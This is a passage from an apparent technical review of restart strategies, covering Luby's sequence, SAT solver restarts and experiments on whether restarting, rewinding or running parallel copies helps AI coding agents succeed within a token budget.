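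When the distribution of completion times is unknown, one can use the universal sequence of cut-offs from Luby and colleagues, which begins 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4. Each stage repeats the whole sequence so far and then adds a run twice as long as the longest one yet, so the next eight runs are those seven again and then one of 8. The first 15 runs include eight of 1 step, four of 2, two of 4 and one of 8, so each length receives 8 steps in total. Because the number of different lengths grows only with the logarithm of the total time, the sequence spends a fair share of its time on runs of about the best length, whatever that is. If the best fixed cut-off takes M* steps on average, the sequence takes at most a constant times M*·log M*. Luby and colleagues also proved that no strategy that starts without knowledge of the distribution can do better by more than a constant factor.

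A logarithmic factor can still be large. If every run needs 50 to 60 steps to finish, the sequence can't succeed until its first run of 64, which comes after 384 steps of shorter runs. It finishes after about 439 steps on average, eight times as long as a single uninterrupted run. Given the success rates above, the sequence would need roughly 6,000 backtracks on the logistics problem, a little over three times as many as the best fixed cut-off but a small fraction of the number needed with a cut-off of 128,000.

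Gomes and colleagues say that the sequence often converges too slowly in practice. They point out that the theorem assumes no prior knowledge and unlimited time, whereas people usually have some experience of similar problems, and good cut-offs tend to be similar within one kind of problem. A common compromise is to multiply every term in the sequence by a sensible minimum run length. With a minimum of 50 steps, the task that takes 50 to 60 steps would finish on the third run, after about 155 steps in total.

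Doubling the cut-off after every failure can be much slower than keeping it fixed. Ashur and Har-Peled describe an algorithm that finishes after one second with probability 1% and otherwise runs forever. With a fixed cut-off of one second, it takes 100 seconds on average. With doubling, each attempt fails 99% of the time and the next cut-off is twice as long, so the expected time is infinite. They propose drawing each cut-off t at random with probability proportional to 1/t², which has nearly the same guarantee as the universal sequence.

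*Faster Sampling-Based Motion Planning via Restarts* (Amato, Ashur and Har-Peled, 2025) tested these strategies on programs that plan a robot's movements by random exploration. The strategies made planning about three times as fast, or more, on many tasks where run times varied widely, such as guiding an object through a narrow gap. They gave no advantage in a maze where run times were stable, which is consistent with the restart condition.

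Estimating the best cut-off from data is difficult even with many repeated runs. Lorenz and Nickerl ran a local search solver called probSAT 300 times on each of 1,632 formulas. Choosing the best cut-off for each formula in hindsight would have made the solver 1.39 times as fast on average. Cut-offs calculated from fitted distributions made it at most 1.30 times as fast, because the smooth curves missed details in the early part of the data. When a machine-learning system predicted cut-offs for new formulas, the solver was only 1.06 times as fast overall, though more than 1.21 times as fast on hard formulas.

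### Restarts that keep what the solver has learned

The formula describes a *cold restart*, which keeps nothing from the abandoned run. Modern satisfiability solvers mostly use *state-preserving restarts*. Like Relsat, they avoid repeating the choices that led to a dead end, by adding a new constraint called a *learned clause*. A restart undoes the current choices but keeps the learned clauses, the scores that determine which variable to try next, and usually the last value of each variable. According to Zhang, Chen and Cai (2024), in *Revisiting Restarts of CDCL*, such solvers may restart hundreds of times a second. (CDCL stands for conflict-driven clause learning.)

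The restart formula doesn't apply to SAT solvers that keep learned clauses, scores and values after a restart, because their successive runs are neither independent nor identically distributed. Clauses learned in an abandoned run can shorten the next one, but the saved scores and values can lead the solver straight back to the region it has just left. Li, Fleming and colleagues (2020) report in *Towards a Complexity-theoretic Understanding of Restarts in SAT solvers* that researchers no longer accept heavy tails as the explanation for why restarts help these solvers. A rival explanation is that restarts lead to better learned clauses.

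Li and colleagues prove that restarting can make a solver that learns clauses exponentially faster by letting it escape bad early choices. In their construction, a few key variables must all be true, and the solver sets each one at random. With 10 such variables, about one attempt in 1,024 gets them all right, after which the rest is easy. A solver that restarts after every wrong value therefore needs about 1,024 short attempts on average. A solver that can't restart almost always enters a part of the search with no solution, and must prove that none exists before it can leave, which takes exponential time. The proof uses an idealised solver that always knows which variables to set first, so it doesn't show how much restarts help in practice.

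Zhang and colleagues tested what information a solver should keep when it restarts. They kept the frequent restarts and added a few more, typically about three per problem, that also erased one kind of information. In every comparison, deleting all the learned clauses reduced the number of unsatisfiable problems solved by 6 to 12, from the 113 to 147 that the unmodified solvers solved. The number of satisfiable problems solved stayed the same or rose by up to 7. Randomising the order of the variables while keeping the clauses worked best overall, with 4 to 9 more problems solved in each comparison.

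The small gains are less certain than the losses, because Zhang and colleagues ran each solver once per problem and reported the best of ten settings for timing the extra restarts. But the difference between satisfiable and unsatisfiable problems makes sense. On an unsatisfiable problem, the learned clauses record what the solver has ruled out, so deleting them forces it to repeat that work. On a satisfiable problem, the solver only has to reach a region that contains a solution, and old clauses may do little to help it get there.

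The best time to restart also depends on the problem. Biere and Fröhlich's *Evaluating CDCL Restart Schemes* reports that the best fixed interval between restarts varied with the class of problem and with whether it had a solution. *A Reinforcement Learning based Reset Policy for CDCL SAT Solvers* (2024) describes a policy that learns during the run when to erase more of the solver's state than an ordinary restart does, and reports better results from tests in four current solvers.

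### What the formula assumes

The formula and Luby's theorem both require independent runs, restarts that take no time, and a reliable way to recognise success. Backtracking solvers nearly meet all three requirements, but other systems may not.

Independence means that each new run is a fresh draw from the distribution for the same task, so data pooled from many tasks can be badly misleading. In the first section's mixture of tasks with a 10% and a 1% chance of finishing at each step, restarting would save nothing, because each task is memoryless and a restart can't turn a hard task into an easy one. Yet the pooled mean is 55 steps, and a run that has lasted 50 steps has about 99 more to go on average, so the restart condition appears to hold. Applied to the pooled data, the formula wrongly predicts that a cut-off of 20 steps would reduce the mean to about 25. The Copilot turns discussed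 earlier, with a median of 63 seconds and a mean of 396, would easily pass the median test, but this result is invalid too because they also pool different tasks.

Runs on a single task can also be too similar for a restart to help. If an agent always picks the most probable action and its tools respond the same way each time, a restart will mostly reproduce the run it replaced.

If each restart adds r steps, the condition becomes R(c) > μ + r, and the best cut-off moves later. For the lognormal distribution in the table above, setting r to 10 moves the best cut-off from 7 steps to about 30 and raises the mean from 25 to 37, still well below the 62 steps without restarts. Only work outside the run, such as restoring a database that the abandoned run changed, counts towards r. T already includes the time a new run spends rereading files.

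A solver can check a proposed solution almost instantly, so a short run that ends has succeeded. Without such a check, restarts favour runs that finish quickly, even if their answers are wrong. Suppose again that half the runs take 10 steps and half take 1,000, but 40% of the short runs and 10% of the long ones end with a wrong answer. Without restarts, 25% of answers are wrong. A cut-off of 10 steps reduces the mean from 505 steps to 20, but it accepts answers only from short runs, so the error rate rises to 40%. With the same cut-off and a perfect check, finding an answer would take about 33 steps on average, and every answer returned would be correct.

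## Do restarts help AI agents?

Restarting an agent from scratch has rarely helped in experiments so far, at least when the new run had to fit within the first run's remaining budget. Restarts that keep some of the earlier work have done better, but mostly in tests that gave the agent a larger total budget.

The restart formula compares average times to a solution. An agent can also stop without a solution, and the person paying for it usually has a budget, so it is more useful to compare chances of success. Let B be the budget for a task and t the amount the current run has used. Write V(t) for the chance that this run succeeds if it continues, and R(B − t) for the chance that a fresh run on the same task succeeds within the rest of the budget. A cold restart raises the chance of success exactly when

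R(B − t) > V(t).

A fresh run has a smaller budget than the first run had and must read the same files again, so restarting is the better choice only if the current run is doing clearly worse than an average run on that task. Someone therefore has to recognise bad runs early.

### Bad runs and hard tasks

Pooling different tasks can make a failure predictor misleading as a guide to restarts, as it did with the restart formula. Suppose an agent always solves task A in about 20 steps and always fails task B after about 60. In the pooled runs, length predicts failure perfectly, because every run that passes step 40 is an attempt at task B. But restarting one of those runs would only lead to another 60-step failure.

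This kind of confounding affects the finding that failed runs are longer than successful ones. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mehtiyev and Assunção in which the apparent link between length and failure shifted substantially after controlling for the task. In their own analysis of 147,002 recorded runs, Srinivasan and colleagues found that outcomes depended strongly on the task. The runs came from four settings, which combined two agent frameworks (OpenHands and SWE-agent) with three open models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tendency of runs on the same task to share an outcome was between 0.71 and 0.82.

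The usual score for a failure predictor is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen successful run above a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.50 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A *pooled* AUC compares runs from all tasks. A *within-task* AUC compares only runs of the same task, which is what matters for a restart. Srinivasan and colleagues built a predictor that used only how often other runs on the same task had succeeded. Its pooled AUC was 0.97, but its within-task AUC was 0.50 because it gave every run of a task the same rating.

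They then tried to predict outcomes from the first 20,000 tokens of each run. In the main corpus, the issue description alone gave a pooled AUC of 0.57, and adding counts of files inspected, repeated commands, errors, edits and tests raised it to 0.61. The within-task AUC was 0.49 to 0.50 in all four settings, no better than chance. It was still 0.50 when they trained a model only on comparisons between successful and failed runs of the same task (38,447 pairs), and when they fine-tuned a small language model to read the recent transcript (95% interval 0.48 to 0.51). The result was the same for tasks that the agent usually solved and tasks that it usually failed.

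A weak signal appeared later in the run. The within-task AUC in the main corpus rose to 0.54 at 40,000 tokens and 0.56 at 60,000, when fewer than a quarter of the runs were still going. Even at the end, comparing the agent's final edits with the places that the correct patch changes gave an AUC of only 0.62.

Srinivasan and colleagues describe two other 2026 studies with similar results. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues found high pooled scores but near-chance ranking within tasks. Their result is not fully independent, because some of their data came from the same main corpus. Bulut found little within-problem signal in mathematical reasoning, and also found that continuing a line of reasoning there beat starting again with the same number of tokens.

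### One budget for both runs

Srinivasan and colleagues simulated restarts using the recorded runs. They stopped a run at 20,000 tokens and replaced it with another recorded run of the same task. The replacement counted as a success only if it had solved the issue within the remaining budget, which was 55,000 tokens when the total was 75,000.

They compared three policies: letting every run continue, restarting runs whose predicted chance of success was below a threshold, and restarting the same share of runs at random. The table shows the percentage of runs that reached a solution within 75,000 tokens when the two restart policies restarted half the runs still active.

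| Setting | Continue | Restart the low-scoring half | Restart a random half |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2 | 41.5 | 42.0 |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7 | 20.7 | 18.7 |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1 | 35.8 | 36.4 |

Continuing did better in every setting and used fewer tokens. In the SWE-agent setting, it averaged 68,100 tokens, compared with 69,930 for restarting the low-scoring half.

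The random column also shows how well the restarted runs did. In the first setting, half the runs continued with a success rate of 46.2%, and the overall rate was 42.0%, so the restarted half must have succeeded about 38% of the time, nearly a fifth less often than the runs that continued. The shorter budget is enough to explain the loss. Under the lognormal curve fitted to this corpus earlier, about 93% of runs finish within 75,000 tokens but only 69% within 55,000. If success were unrelated to length, restarting would lose about a quarter of the solutions. The actual loss is a little smaller, probably because successful runs tend to be shorter. In the SWE-agent setting, where many runs need more than 75,000 tokens even without a restart, the same calculation gives the restarted runs a success rate of only about 9%.

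The restart condition predicts these results. Solvers gained from short cut-offs because some of their runs finished almost at once, but almost no run in the main corpus finishes within 20,000 tokens. Restarting a run at that point discards its work, and the new run has almost no chance of finishing that quickly.

Without a limit on total tokens, a restart hardly changed the success rate. The predictor-guided and random policies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other in every setting. This makes sense if the predictor can't distinguish between runs of the same task, because the replacement is then another random run of that task.

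Srinivasan and colleagues repeated the replay for four budgets, seven thresholds, both restart policies and all four settings, for a total of 224 combinations. In 216 of them, continuing was at least as good as restarting on both success rate and token use, and strictly better on at least one. Seven others, all at the smallest budget, were exact ties. In the last, restarting raised the success rate by 0.0033 percentage points but used 376 more tokens per run. The total of 216 is weaker evidence than it seems, because half of the combinations had budgets of 30,000 or 50,000 tokens. Those budgets left the replacement run with 10,000 or 30,000 tokens, too few for at least 91% of runs to finish. The budgets of 75,000 and 100,000 tokens are a fairer test. There, continuing was better by the same criterion in 111 of 112 combinations, though these share the same recorded runs and so are far from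 independent.

### How a useless predictor can beat chance

In two of the four settings, restarting low-scoring runs beat restarting random ones by up to 1.98 percentage points. This seems odd because the predictor ranks runs of the same task no better than chance.

If two tasks are equally common, a policy can do better than random restarts even if it treats all runs of a task alike. For example, a run on the easy task might succeed 80% of the time if it continues and 60% if it restarts on the remaining budget, while the figures for the hard task are 10% and 5%. Never restarting then gives an overall success rate of 45%, and restarting half the runs at random gives 38.75%. Restarting every run on the hard task and none on the easy one gives 42.5%, which is 3.75 points better than random restarts because restarting does less damage on the hard task.

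Srinivasan and colleagues separate this effect from real detection of bad runs. For run i, let v_i be the change in its chance of success if it restarts, and let D_i be how much more likely the predictor-guided policy is to restart it than the random policy. The difference between the two policies is the average of D_i·v_i over all runs. If D̄ and v̄ are the averages for the run's task, this splits exactly into

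average of D̄·v̄ + average of (D_i − D̄)(v_i − v̄).

The first term measures the choice of tasks. The second measures the choice of runs within a task, and is positive only if the policy tends to restart the runs that gain most from restarting. In the SWE-agent setting, the choice of tasks contributed 1.75 of the 1.98 points. Across the four settings, the choice of runs contributed between −0.11 and +0.24 points.

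In the other two settings, the predictor did worse than chance because it assigned more restarts to tasks where restarting did more harm than average. This can happen if hard tasks also need long runs, which the reduced budget cuts off.

A comparison with random stopping can therefore make a restart policy look useful when it isn't. If the information is really about tasks, it is better used before the run starts. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues reach this conclusion and recommend dividing the budget between tasks. The choice of framework can matter too. On the 7,102 tasks that both frameworks attempted with Qwen3.5, SWE-agent solved 47.3% and OpenHands 33.2%. But SWE-agent's runs are longer, and a limit of 75,000 tokens narrows the gap to 28.7% against 27.2%, measured on the full sets of replayed runs.

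The replay tests only one restart per task, always from scratch and at 20,000 tokens. A later cut-off would give a slightly better signal but leave less budget for the new run. All the models are open, and stronger models could fail in ways that are easier or harder to recognise. The predictors are small and read only the transcript. Researchers have also built monitors that read a model's internal activations, which might distinguish runs that look alike in text, but the replay didn't include them.

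### Measuring the chance of success step by step

Researchers can measure V(t), rather than predict it, by resuming a run from the same point many times. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this for 47 failed runs of Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 100 steps. They rebuilt the agent's files by replaying its commands, checked that the output matched the original, and let the agent continue 8 to 32 times from selected steps. Each failed run needed about 331 continuations, so the method is a research tool and takes far too much computation to use for deciding when to restart.

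In these measurements, runs often went wrong early. The largest drop in the chance of success came a median of 28% of the way through the run, usually before or at the agent's first edit. In one run on Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, the agent had read the relevant class by step 5, and 9 of 32 continuations from there succeeded. At step 6, it decided that the problem lay in a different class and searched for that class. None of the 32 continuations after that search succeeded. The search itself was harmless, and the failures came from the agent's mistake about where the problem lay.

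Runs of the same task can differ greatly in their chances of success a quarter of the way through, but a monitor could miss the difference, partly because the decisive step may look like ordinary reading. When Shen and colleagues asked four OpenAI models to find the first mistake in each failed run, only 7 of the 188 answers pointed to the step with the largest drop in the chance of success. The two newest models also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs.

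Shen and colleagues then calculated the success rates of different restart policies if the new run had only the steps that the old one hadn't used. These rates are for a random run on the affected tasks.

| Restart policy | Mean restart step | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 0.44 |
| When the measured values favour a restart | 7 | 0.57 |
| When the measured chance is reliably below 15% | 43 | 0.53 |
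| At the first mistake according to GPT-6.1 Sol | 19 | 0.40 |
| At the first mistake according to OpenAI o3 | 44 | 0.41 |
| Always at step 10 | 10 | 0.37 |
| Always at step 30 | 30 | 0.27 |
| Always at step 50 | 50 | 0.05 |

Every fixed cut-off does worse than continuing, and later cut-offs do worse than earlier ones, which is consistent with the replay by Srinivasan and colleagues. The gain from 0.44 to 0.57 shows the possible benefit of better information, but it assumes that the policy never restarts a run that would have succeeded.

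It also depends on noisy estimates, so Shen and colleagues carried out 240 real restarts, eight for each of the 30 runs whose measured values favoured restarting. Of these restarts, 39% succeeded, compared with a predicted 45% and an estimated 26% for continuing. However, 13 of the 30 restart points were at step 0, where continuing and restarting are the same thing, so any difference there comes from picking tasks whose two estimates differed by chance. The later restart points are better evidence. At the ten later points on Django and Matplotlib issues, 37 of 80 restarts (46%) succeeded, compared with an average estimated chance of 23% for continuing. The true difference is probably somewhat smaller, because these points were chosen partly for their low estimates for continuing.

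Even perfect timing would raise the overall success rate only slightly. Of the 150 issues that Shen and colleagues started with, 77 had eight successes in eight runs and 28 had none. The failed runs in the study came from the 21 issues that had between two and six successes. A gain of 13 percentage points on those issues, which are 14% of the total, would raise the overall rate by about two points.

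### Stopping to save tokens

A monitor that can't tell a bad run from a hard task may still help stop work that is unlikely to succeed. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, built one from a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. It reads the issue, the agent's last eight steps and the latest step that changed the code. Its training data include the final outcomes and how many of the initially failing tests the agent's code passed at intermediate points. The monitor can raise an alarm from step 20 onwards, in runs of up to 100 steps.

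Wang and colleagues set the alarm's threshold by the share of successful runs it may stop by mistake. At a target of 5%, the alarm saved between 14.6% and 20.4% of all tokens on four models, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For Qwen3.6-27B, their percentages imply that it stopped 67 of 500 test runs, of which 51 would have failed and 16 would have succeeded. Stopping them would lower the success rate from 66.6% to 63.4% and save 20.4% of all tokens, which works out to about 16% fewer tokens per solved issue.

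Much of this saving is available without a monitor. A rule that looked only at the number of steps saved 11.4% on the same model with the same target. Removing the monitor's recent-steps window did lower the share of failing runs caught from 30.5% to 22.8%, but the window could still be picking up how hard the task is for this agent. Wang and colleagues report how well the monitor ranks runs across all tasks, not within each task, so their results don't contradict Srinivasan and colleagues, who found that a similar monitor ranked runs within a task at close to chance. A signal that ranks runs only across tasks is enough to decide when to give up on a task, but not to tell whether a second attempt would go better.

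### Restarting with the old edits

Wang and colleagues also tested two kinds of restart after the alarm. In a cold restart, the agent began with the original code and no memory of the earlier conversation. In the other, which they call RestartSmart, the agent began the same way but could inspect the old run's edits and apply or remove them with one command. The instructions warned that these edits might be wrong.

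This experiment used a more sensitive alarm, with a target of 25% false alarms. It stopped 194 of the 500 runs on Qwen3.6-27B. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| After the alarm | Solved, of 80 runs that would have succeeded | Solved, of 114 that would have failed | Total solved | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Cold restart | 58 | 23 | 81 | 18.2% |
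| Restart with old edits | 73 | 33 | 106 | 43.8% |

The cold restarts solved almost exactly as many issues as continuing would have, raising the overall success rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%. This is the expected result if the alarm identifies hard tasks but does not identify which runs of a task are going badly, since a fresh run is then as likely to succeed as the old one. With the old edits available, the success rate rose to 71.8%.

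The saved edits helped more of the failing runs succeed on the second attempt, and far fewer of the good runs were lost. The drop in lost runs may be partly due to timing. The program let the old run continue after the alarm until it had made no edits for five steps, so the saved edits from a run that was about to succeed may already have contained the correct fix. When Wang and colleagues stopped the run as soon as the alarm went off, the share of good runs lost rose from 8.8% to 18.8%.

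On two other models, restarting with the old edits raised the success rate by 3.0 to 4.0 points, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points for a cold restart. Within each model, the difference between the two kinds of restart could be due to chance. The small gains from cold restarts suggest that the alarm may carry some information about individual runs on these models.

These results are hard to compare with the replay, mainly because the budgets differed. Wang and colleagues gave every retry a fresh 100 steps, so an issue that triggered the alarm at step 60 could use 160 steps in total, while runs that continued had only 100. In the replay by Srinivasan and colleagues, the first 20,000 tokens came out of the same budget as the retry, which was the main reason restarts lost. A fresh budget removes that disadvantage but uses more tokens.

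The difference would probably decide whether cold restarts help. Shen and colleagues used the same model, agent framework, benchmark and step limit, but turned off the model's explicit reasoning. In their data, a fresh run on one of the affected tasks had only about a 2% chance of success if it began after step 50 and had to finish by step 100. A restart that keeps the old edits might do better, because the agent can skip some of the exploration. Neither study shows whether it would still beat continuing the original run on a shared budget.

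### Rewinding to a checkpoint

An agent can also return to an earlier point in a task instead of starting over. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that saves the conversation and working files at every call to the model. If the agent decides it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned. The program then restores the files and conversation to that point and adds the note.

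They tested this on MettleBench, their own set of 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. Each time the agent submitted its work, an automatic checker described the first requirement that the work failed. The main comparison was between continuing from the current state and starting over with the original files and a record of earlier failures. They also ran this comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark of command-line tasks. The table gives success rates in percent.

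| Test | Continue | Start over with notes | Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|
| MettleBench, GPT-5.4 | 62.2 | 78.0 | 87.8 |
| MettleBench, GPT-5.4 mini | 33.7 | 43.1 | 51.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 83.1 |

MettleBench is well suited to rewinding because many of its tasks involve commands that can't be undone, such as deleting old versions from a code repository, and doing things in the wrong order can make a later requirement impossible to meet. Every task can be solved without rewinding, but an agent that has destroyed something it needs has almost no chance of succeeding if it continues. In one task, GPT-5.4 mini ran a program that overwrote six deliberately faulty test files. When it continued, it could only make replacements, which didn't match the originals. Starting over restored the files but discarded the repairs it had already made, and all 26 new attempts failed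 at least one requirement. Rewinding to just before the mistake recovered the files and kept the repairs.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, rewinding solved 74 of the 89 tasks, slightly more than the 70 solved by continuing. Starting over solved only 63, which suggests that discarding everything loses useful work when the current state is usually still sound.

In a further, cleaner comparison, Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs in which the agent had continued and failed, and had it try again from identical copies of each run's final state. The agent recovered in 4 of the 50 runs when it had to continue and in 15 when it could rewind.

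All three parts of the method seem necessary. With GPT-5.4 on MettleBench, the success rate was 87.8% with the full method and 62.2% when the agent continued instead of restarting. It was 43.9% when the files weren't restored, 65.9% when the agent kept its old conversation, and 51.2% when it received no note. The low result without a note fits Gumaan's finding that agents repeat a failed action more often once the record of it is gone.

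These tests put no limit on steps, tokens or time. A run ended when it succeeded or when five submissions in a row failed the same requirement. Greater use of these resources alone probably doesn't explain the advantage of rewinding, because the success rate for continuing levelled off while the rate for rewinding kept rising. But the agents had a checker that flagged incorrect work. In ordinary use, an agent may treat incorrect work as finished and never rewind. Rewinding also can't reverse anything outside the working files, such as a message the agent has already sent.

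### Restarts in reasoning and in training

Partial restarts have also shown some promise inside a single chain of reasoning. In *Expanding LLM Reasoning*, Atri and Luo (2026) divided each chain into at most 12 segments, kept nearly all of it and had the model write a new ending. On 100 mathematics problems, one model reached 83.0% accuracy this way, 5.2 points higher than when it generated several complete chains and took the most common answer, with the same amount of generated text. The result for the only other model tested was inconclusive. The comparison also excludes the computation needed to re-read the kept part of the chain. In a separate timing test, partial restarts took 11% longer.

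*LEXIHORIZON* (Nong, Wen and Liu, 2026) uses cold restarts to control extremely long runs while training a search agent. If the agent generates a set amount of text without answering, the program deletes everything except the instructions and the question, and the agent starts again, up to a limited number of times. Generating the discarded text still takes computing time, but the model doesn't learn from it. Fixed cut-offs of this kind reduced success on a fixed budget in the experiments on coding agents, but here the cut-off also determines what the model trains on, so its effect on success isn't the only consideration.

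### Which restart, on which budget?

An agent on a fixed budget should normally continue rather than restart. In the main corpus of Srinivasan and colleagues, restarting at 20,000 of 75,000 tokens cut the chance of success by roughly 18%. A restart would therefore help only if the run's chance of success had already fallen more than 18% below the average for its task, and the predictors could not identify such runs. In the SWE-agent setting, where runs are longer, the chance would have to fall about 70% below average. Repeated tool calls that return the same result are a more promising trigger for a restart than a general failure score, since they are evidence about the run itself. Even then, a restart is useful only on a task that the agent can sometimes solve.

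If the budget allows a second full attempt, the best-supported choice is a restart that keeps useful work and removes the damage. The results for old edits and for rewinding both support this, although the first approach used 44% more tokens and the second relied on a checker. A cold restart with a fresh budget is mostly another draw from the same distribution. It can find a solution that the first run would have missed, but without a good way to recognise bad runs, it loses about as many solutions as it gains.

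None of these experiments on finished agents tests runs that have already lasted many times longer than usual for their task, where a heavy tail would matter most. The cut-off in the replay came before almost any run had finished, and the studies of old edits and measured values limited every run to 100 steps. Zhuang and colleagues set no such limit and found larger gains from rewinding on the tasks where continuing took longest. But they grouped whole tasks by typical length, so their result provides little evidence about unusually long runs of an ordinary task.

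## Does it help to spread effort over several attempts, agents or tasks?

A restart gives one task several attempts in sequence. The same budget could also be used for parallel attempts at that task, attempts by different agents, or attempts at different tasks. Running copies in parallel usually shortens the wait, but it saves compute only if some runs finish very early. When there are many tasks, spreading attempts across them works better than persisting with each task in turn, provided that wrong results rarely pass the check.

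### Copies of one run

Huberman, Lukose and Hogg (1997), in *An Economics Approach to Hard Computational Problems*, used ideas about risk from economics to combine algorithms into a *portfolio*. A portfolio can contain different algorithms or several copies of one. They share computing time, and the search ends when one of them finds a solution.

If k independent runs start together and the first to finish completes the task, the task is unfinished after t steps only if all k runs are still going. The probability of this is S(t)^k, where S(t) is the probability that a single run is still going. This multiplies the exponent of a Pareto tail by k, from (m/t)^α to (m/t)^(kα). For the 11-by-11 Latin square, where α is 0.47, two runs give an exponent of 0.94, so the mean is still infinite. Three runs give 1.41, which makes the mean finite, and five give 2.35, which makes the variance finite too.

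These figures describe elapsed time. Total compute is k times the elapsed time, and it can rise while the elapsed time falls. Suppose again that half the runs on a task take 10 steps and half take 1,000. With two copies, both are long a quarter of the time, so the mean wait is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 1,000, or about 258 steps. Together, the two copies use 515 steps on average, slightly more than the 505 for a single run.

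Whether running copies saves compute depends on the hazard. With k copies, the total exceeds t steps if every copy lasts longer than t/k, which has probability S(t/k)^k. For an exponential distribution, this equals S(t), so copies use no extra compute. If the hazard falls from the first step onwards, the probability is smaller than S(t) and copies save compute. If the hazard rises, it is larger and they use more. A Pareto distribution is an intermediate case because no run can finish before the minimum m, but the hazard falls after that. The table uses the Pareto from the first section, with α = 1.5 and a median of 20 steps, which makes m about 12.6.

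| Copies | Tail exponent | Mean elapsed steps | Mean total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 38 | 38 |
| 2 | 3 | 19 | 38 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 16 | 49 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 15 | 73 |

Running a second copy halves the average wait here without using more total compute, but only because α is exactly 1.5. The second copy would reduce total compute if α were lower and increase it if α were higher. Further copies mostly repeat the minimum work that every attempt requires.

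For agents, running a second copy uses many extra tokens for the time it saves, because the hazard rises in the main corpus of software issues. Under the lognormal curve fitted to that corpus, a single run averages about 49,000 tokens, and the shorter of two runs averages about 41,000. A second copy would therefore cut the wait by 17% but use 65% more tokens, even if the first run to stop were always right.

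### A small share for the second copy

Copies can receive unequal shares of the budget. In their patent on the portfolio method, *Method and system for efficiently allocating resources for solving computationally hard problems*, Huberman and Lukose divide one processor's time unevenly between two copies. A copy that needs t steps and receives a share f of the processor's time finishes after the processor has run t/f steps in total.

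In the example with runs of 10 or 1,000 steps, suppose the main copy gets 90% of the time and the second copy 10%. If the main copy's run is short, the search ends after 11 steps. If only the second copy's run is short, it ends after 100, and if both are long, after 1,111. The mean is about 308 steps, compared with 505 for one copy and 515 for two equal ones. A short run needs so little time that a small share is enough to finish it, and the main copy loses little speed.

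Huberman and Lukose measured this on a problem of colouring a 100-point network with three colours, using the times of 10,000 runs. A 1.3% share for the smaller copy minimised the spread of solution times, and a 6% share minimised the mean. They then used the 1.3% share on 20 other random networks without measuring their run times first. Solving was 22% faster on average and the spread was 10% smaller. Restarting can do better still when the right cut-off is known (it took 20 steps in the example), but running a small second copy doesn't require a cut-off.

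### When different solvers are better than copies

In *Algorithm Portfolio Design*, first presented in 1997, Gomes and Selman (2013) tested whether different solvers make a better portfolio than copies of one. There is no reason to include a solver if another has a higher chance of finishing by every point in time, so they chose two versions of a backtracking solver with different strengths. On an empty 20-by-20 Latin square, the first was more likely to finish within about five backtracks, and the second by any later point.

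With two processors, the best portfolio was two copies of the second solver. With five, replacing two of the five copies of the second solver with the first lowered the expected time but slightly increased the spread. With twenty, the best portfolio was twenty copies of the first solver. Only the fastest run counts, so as the number of runs grows, having some chance of a very short run matters more and avoiding long runs matters less.

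*Artificial Intelligence and Operations Research* (Gomes, 2001) includes a later version of the study, which shows the same shift on a logistics planning problem. Depth-first search finished about half its runs within 500 steps, but about 30% were still going after 10,000. Best-bound search was slower to start but more reliable. Two copies of best-bound search took about 700 steps on average, compared with 4,397 for two copies of depth-first search. With ten processors, however, ten copies of depth-first search had the lowest mean, because the chance that every copy runs beyond 10,000 steps falls from 9% with two copies to about six in a million with ten. Total compute was also lowest with ten processors, so running more copies saved both time and compute here.

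Those experiments each used a single problem, where repeated runs differ only by luck. Across many problems, it also matters whether the same ones are slow for every solver. Wu and van Beek, in *On Portfolios for Backtracking Search in the Presence of Deadlines*, point out that two algorithms can have identical distributions of run times over a set of problems and still need different portfolios. The second algorithm adds nothing if it always takes as long as the first on the same problem, but if their times are unrelated, it may quickly solve problems that the first can't solve quickly.

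Wu and van Beek ran three solvers in a fixed order on scheduling problems from compilers, starting with the one that reasoned least between choices and ending with the one that reasoned most. This could significantly outperform restarting a single solver, which repeats the same method with different random choices, even when the restarts used the best cut-off for each problem.

### Two frameworks with the same model

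Agents' failures are strongly correlated. On the tasks that SWE-agent (47.3% solved) and OpenHands (33.2%) both attempted with the same model, Srinivasan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.67 between the two frameworks' results. Giving each framework one attempt would solve 65% of the tasks (1 − 0.527 × 0.668) if failures were independent, but only 47.3% if OpenHands solved no tasks that SWE-agent missed.

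To estimate where the truth lies, let p₁ and p₂ be the two success rates and ρ the correlation between single-run outcomes on the same task. The chance that both attempts fail is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + ρ·√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

Repeated runs have a correlation of 0.77 for SWE-agent and 0.71 for OpenHands. If 0.67 is the correlation between the two frameworks' success rates across tasks, ρ for one run of each is about 0.67 × √(0.77 × 0.71), or 0.50.

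| Two attempts | Solved if failures were independent | Solved with the estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent twice | 72% | 53% |
| SWE-agent and OpenHands | 65% | 53% |
| OpenHands twice | 55% | 40% |

Correlation between attempts removes most of the benefit of a second one. The weaker framework is about as useful as a second run of the stronger one, because its failures overlap less with the first run's. With only about two runs per task in these settings, chance hides part of the agreement between the frameworks, so this comparison may overstate the benefit of mixing them. A rough correction lowers the middle row to 51%. The calculation also assumes there is a way to tell which of the two answers is right.

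Agents built on different models might differ more in which tasks they fail than two frameworks built around one model. A mixture of agents might also gain more over many attempts, once the stronger agent has solved every task it can. These data can't settle either question.

### One attempt per task

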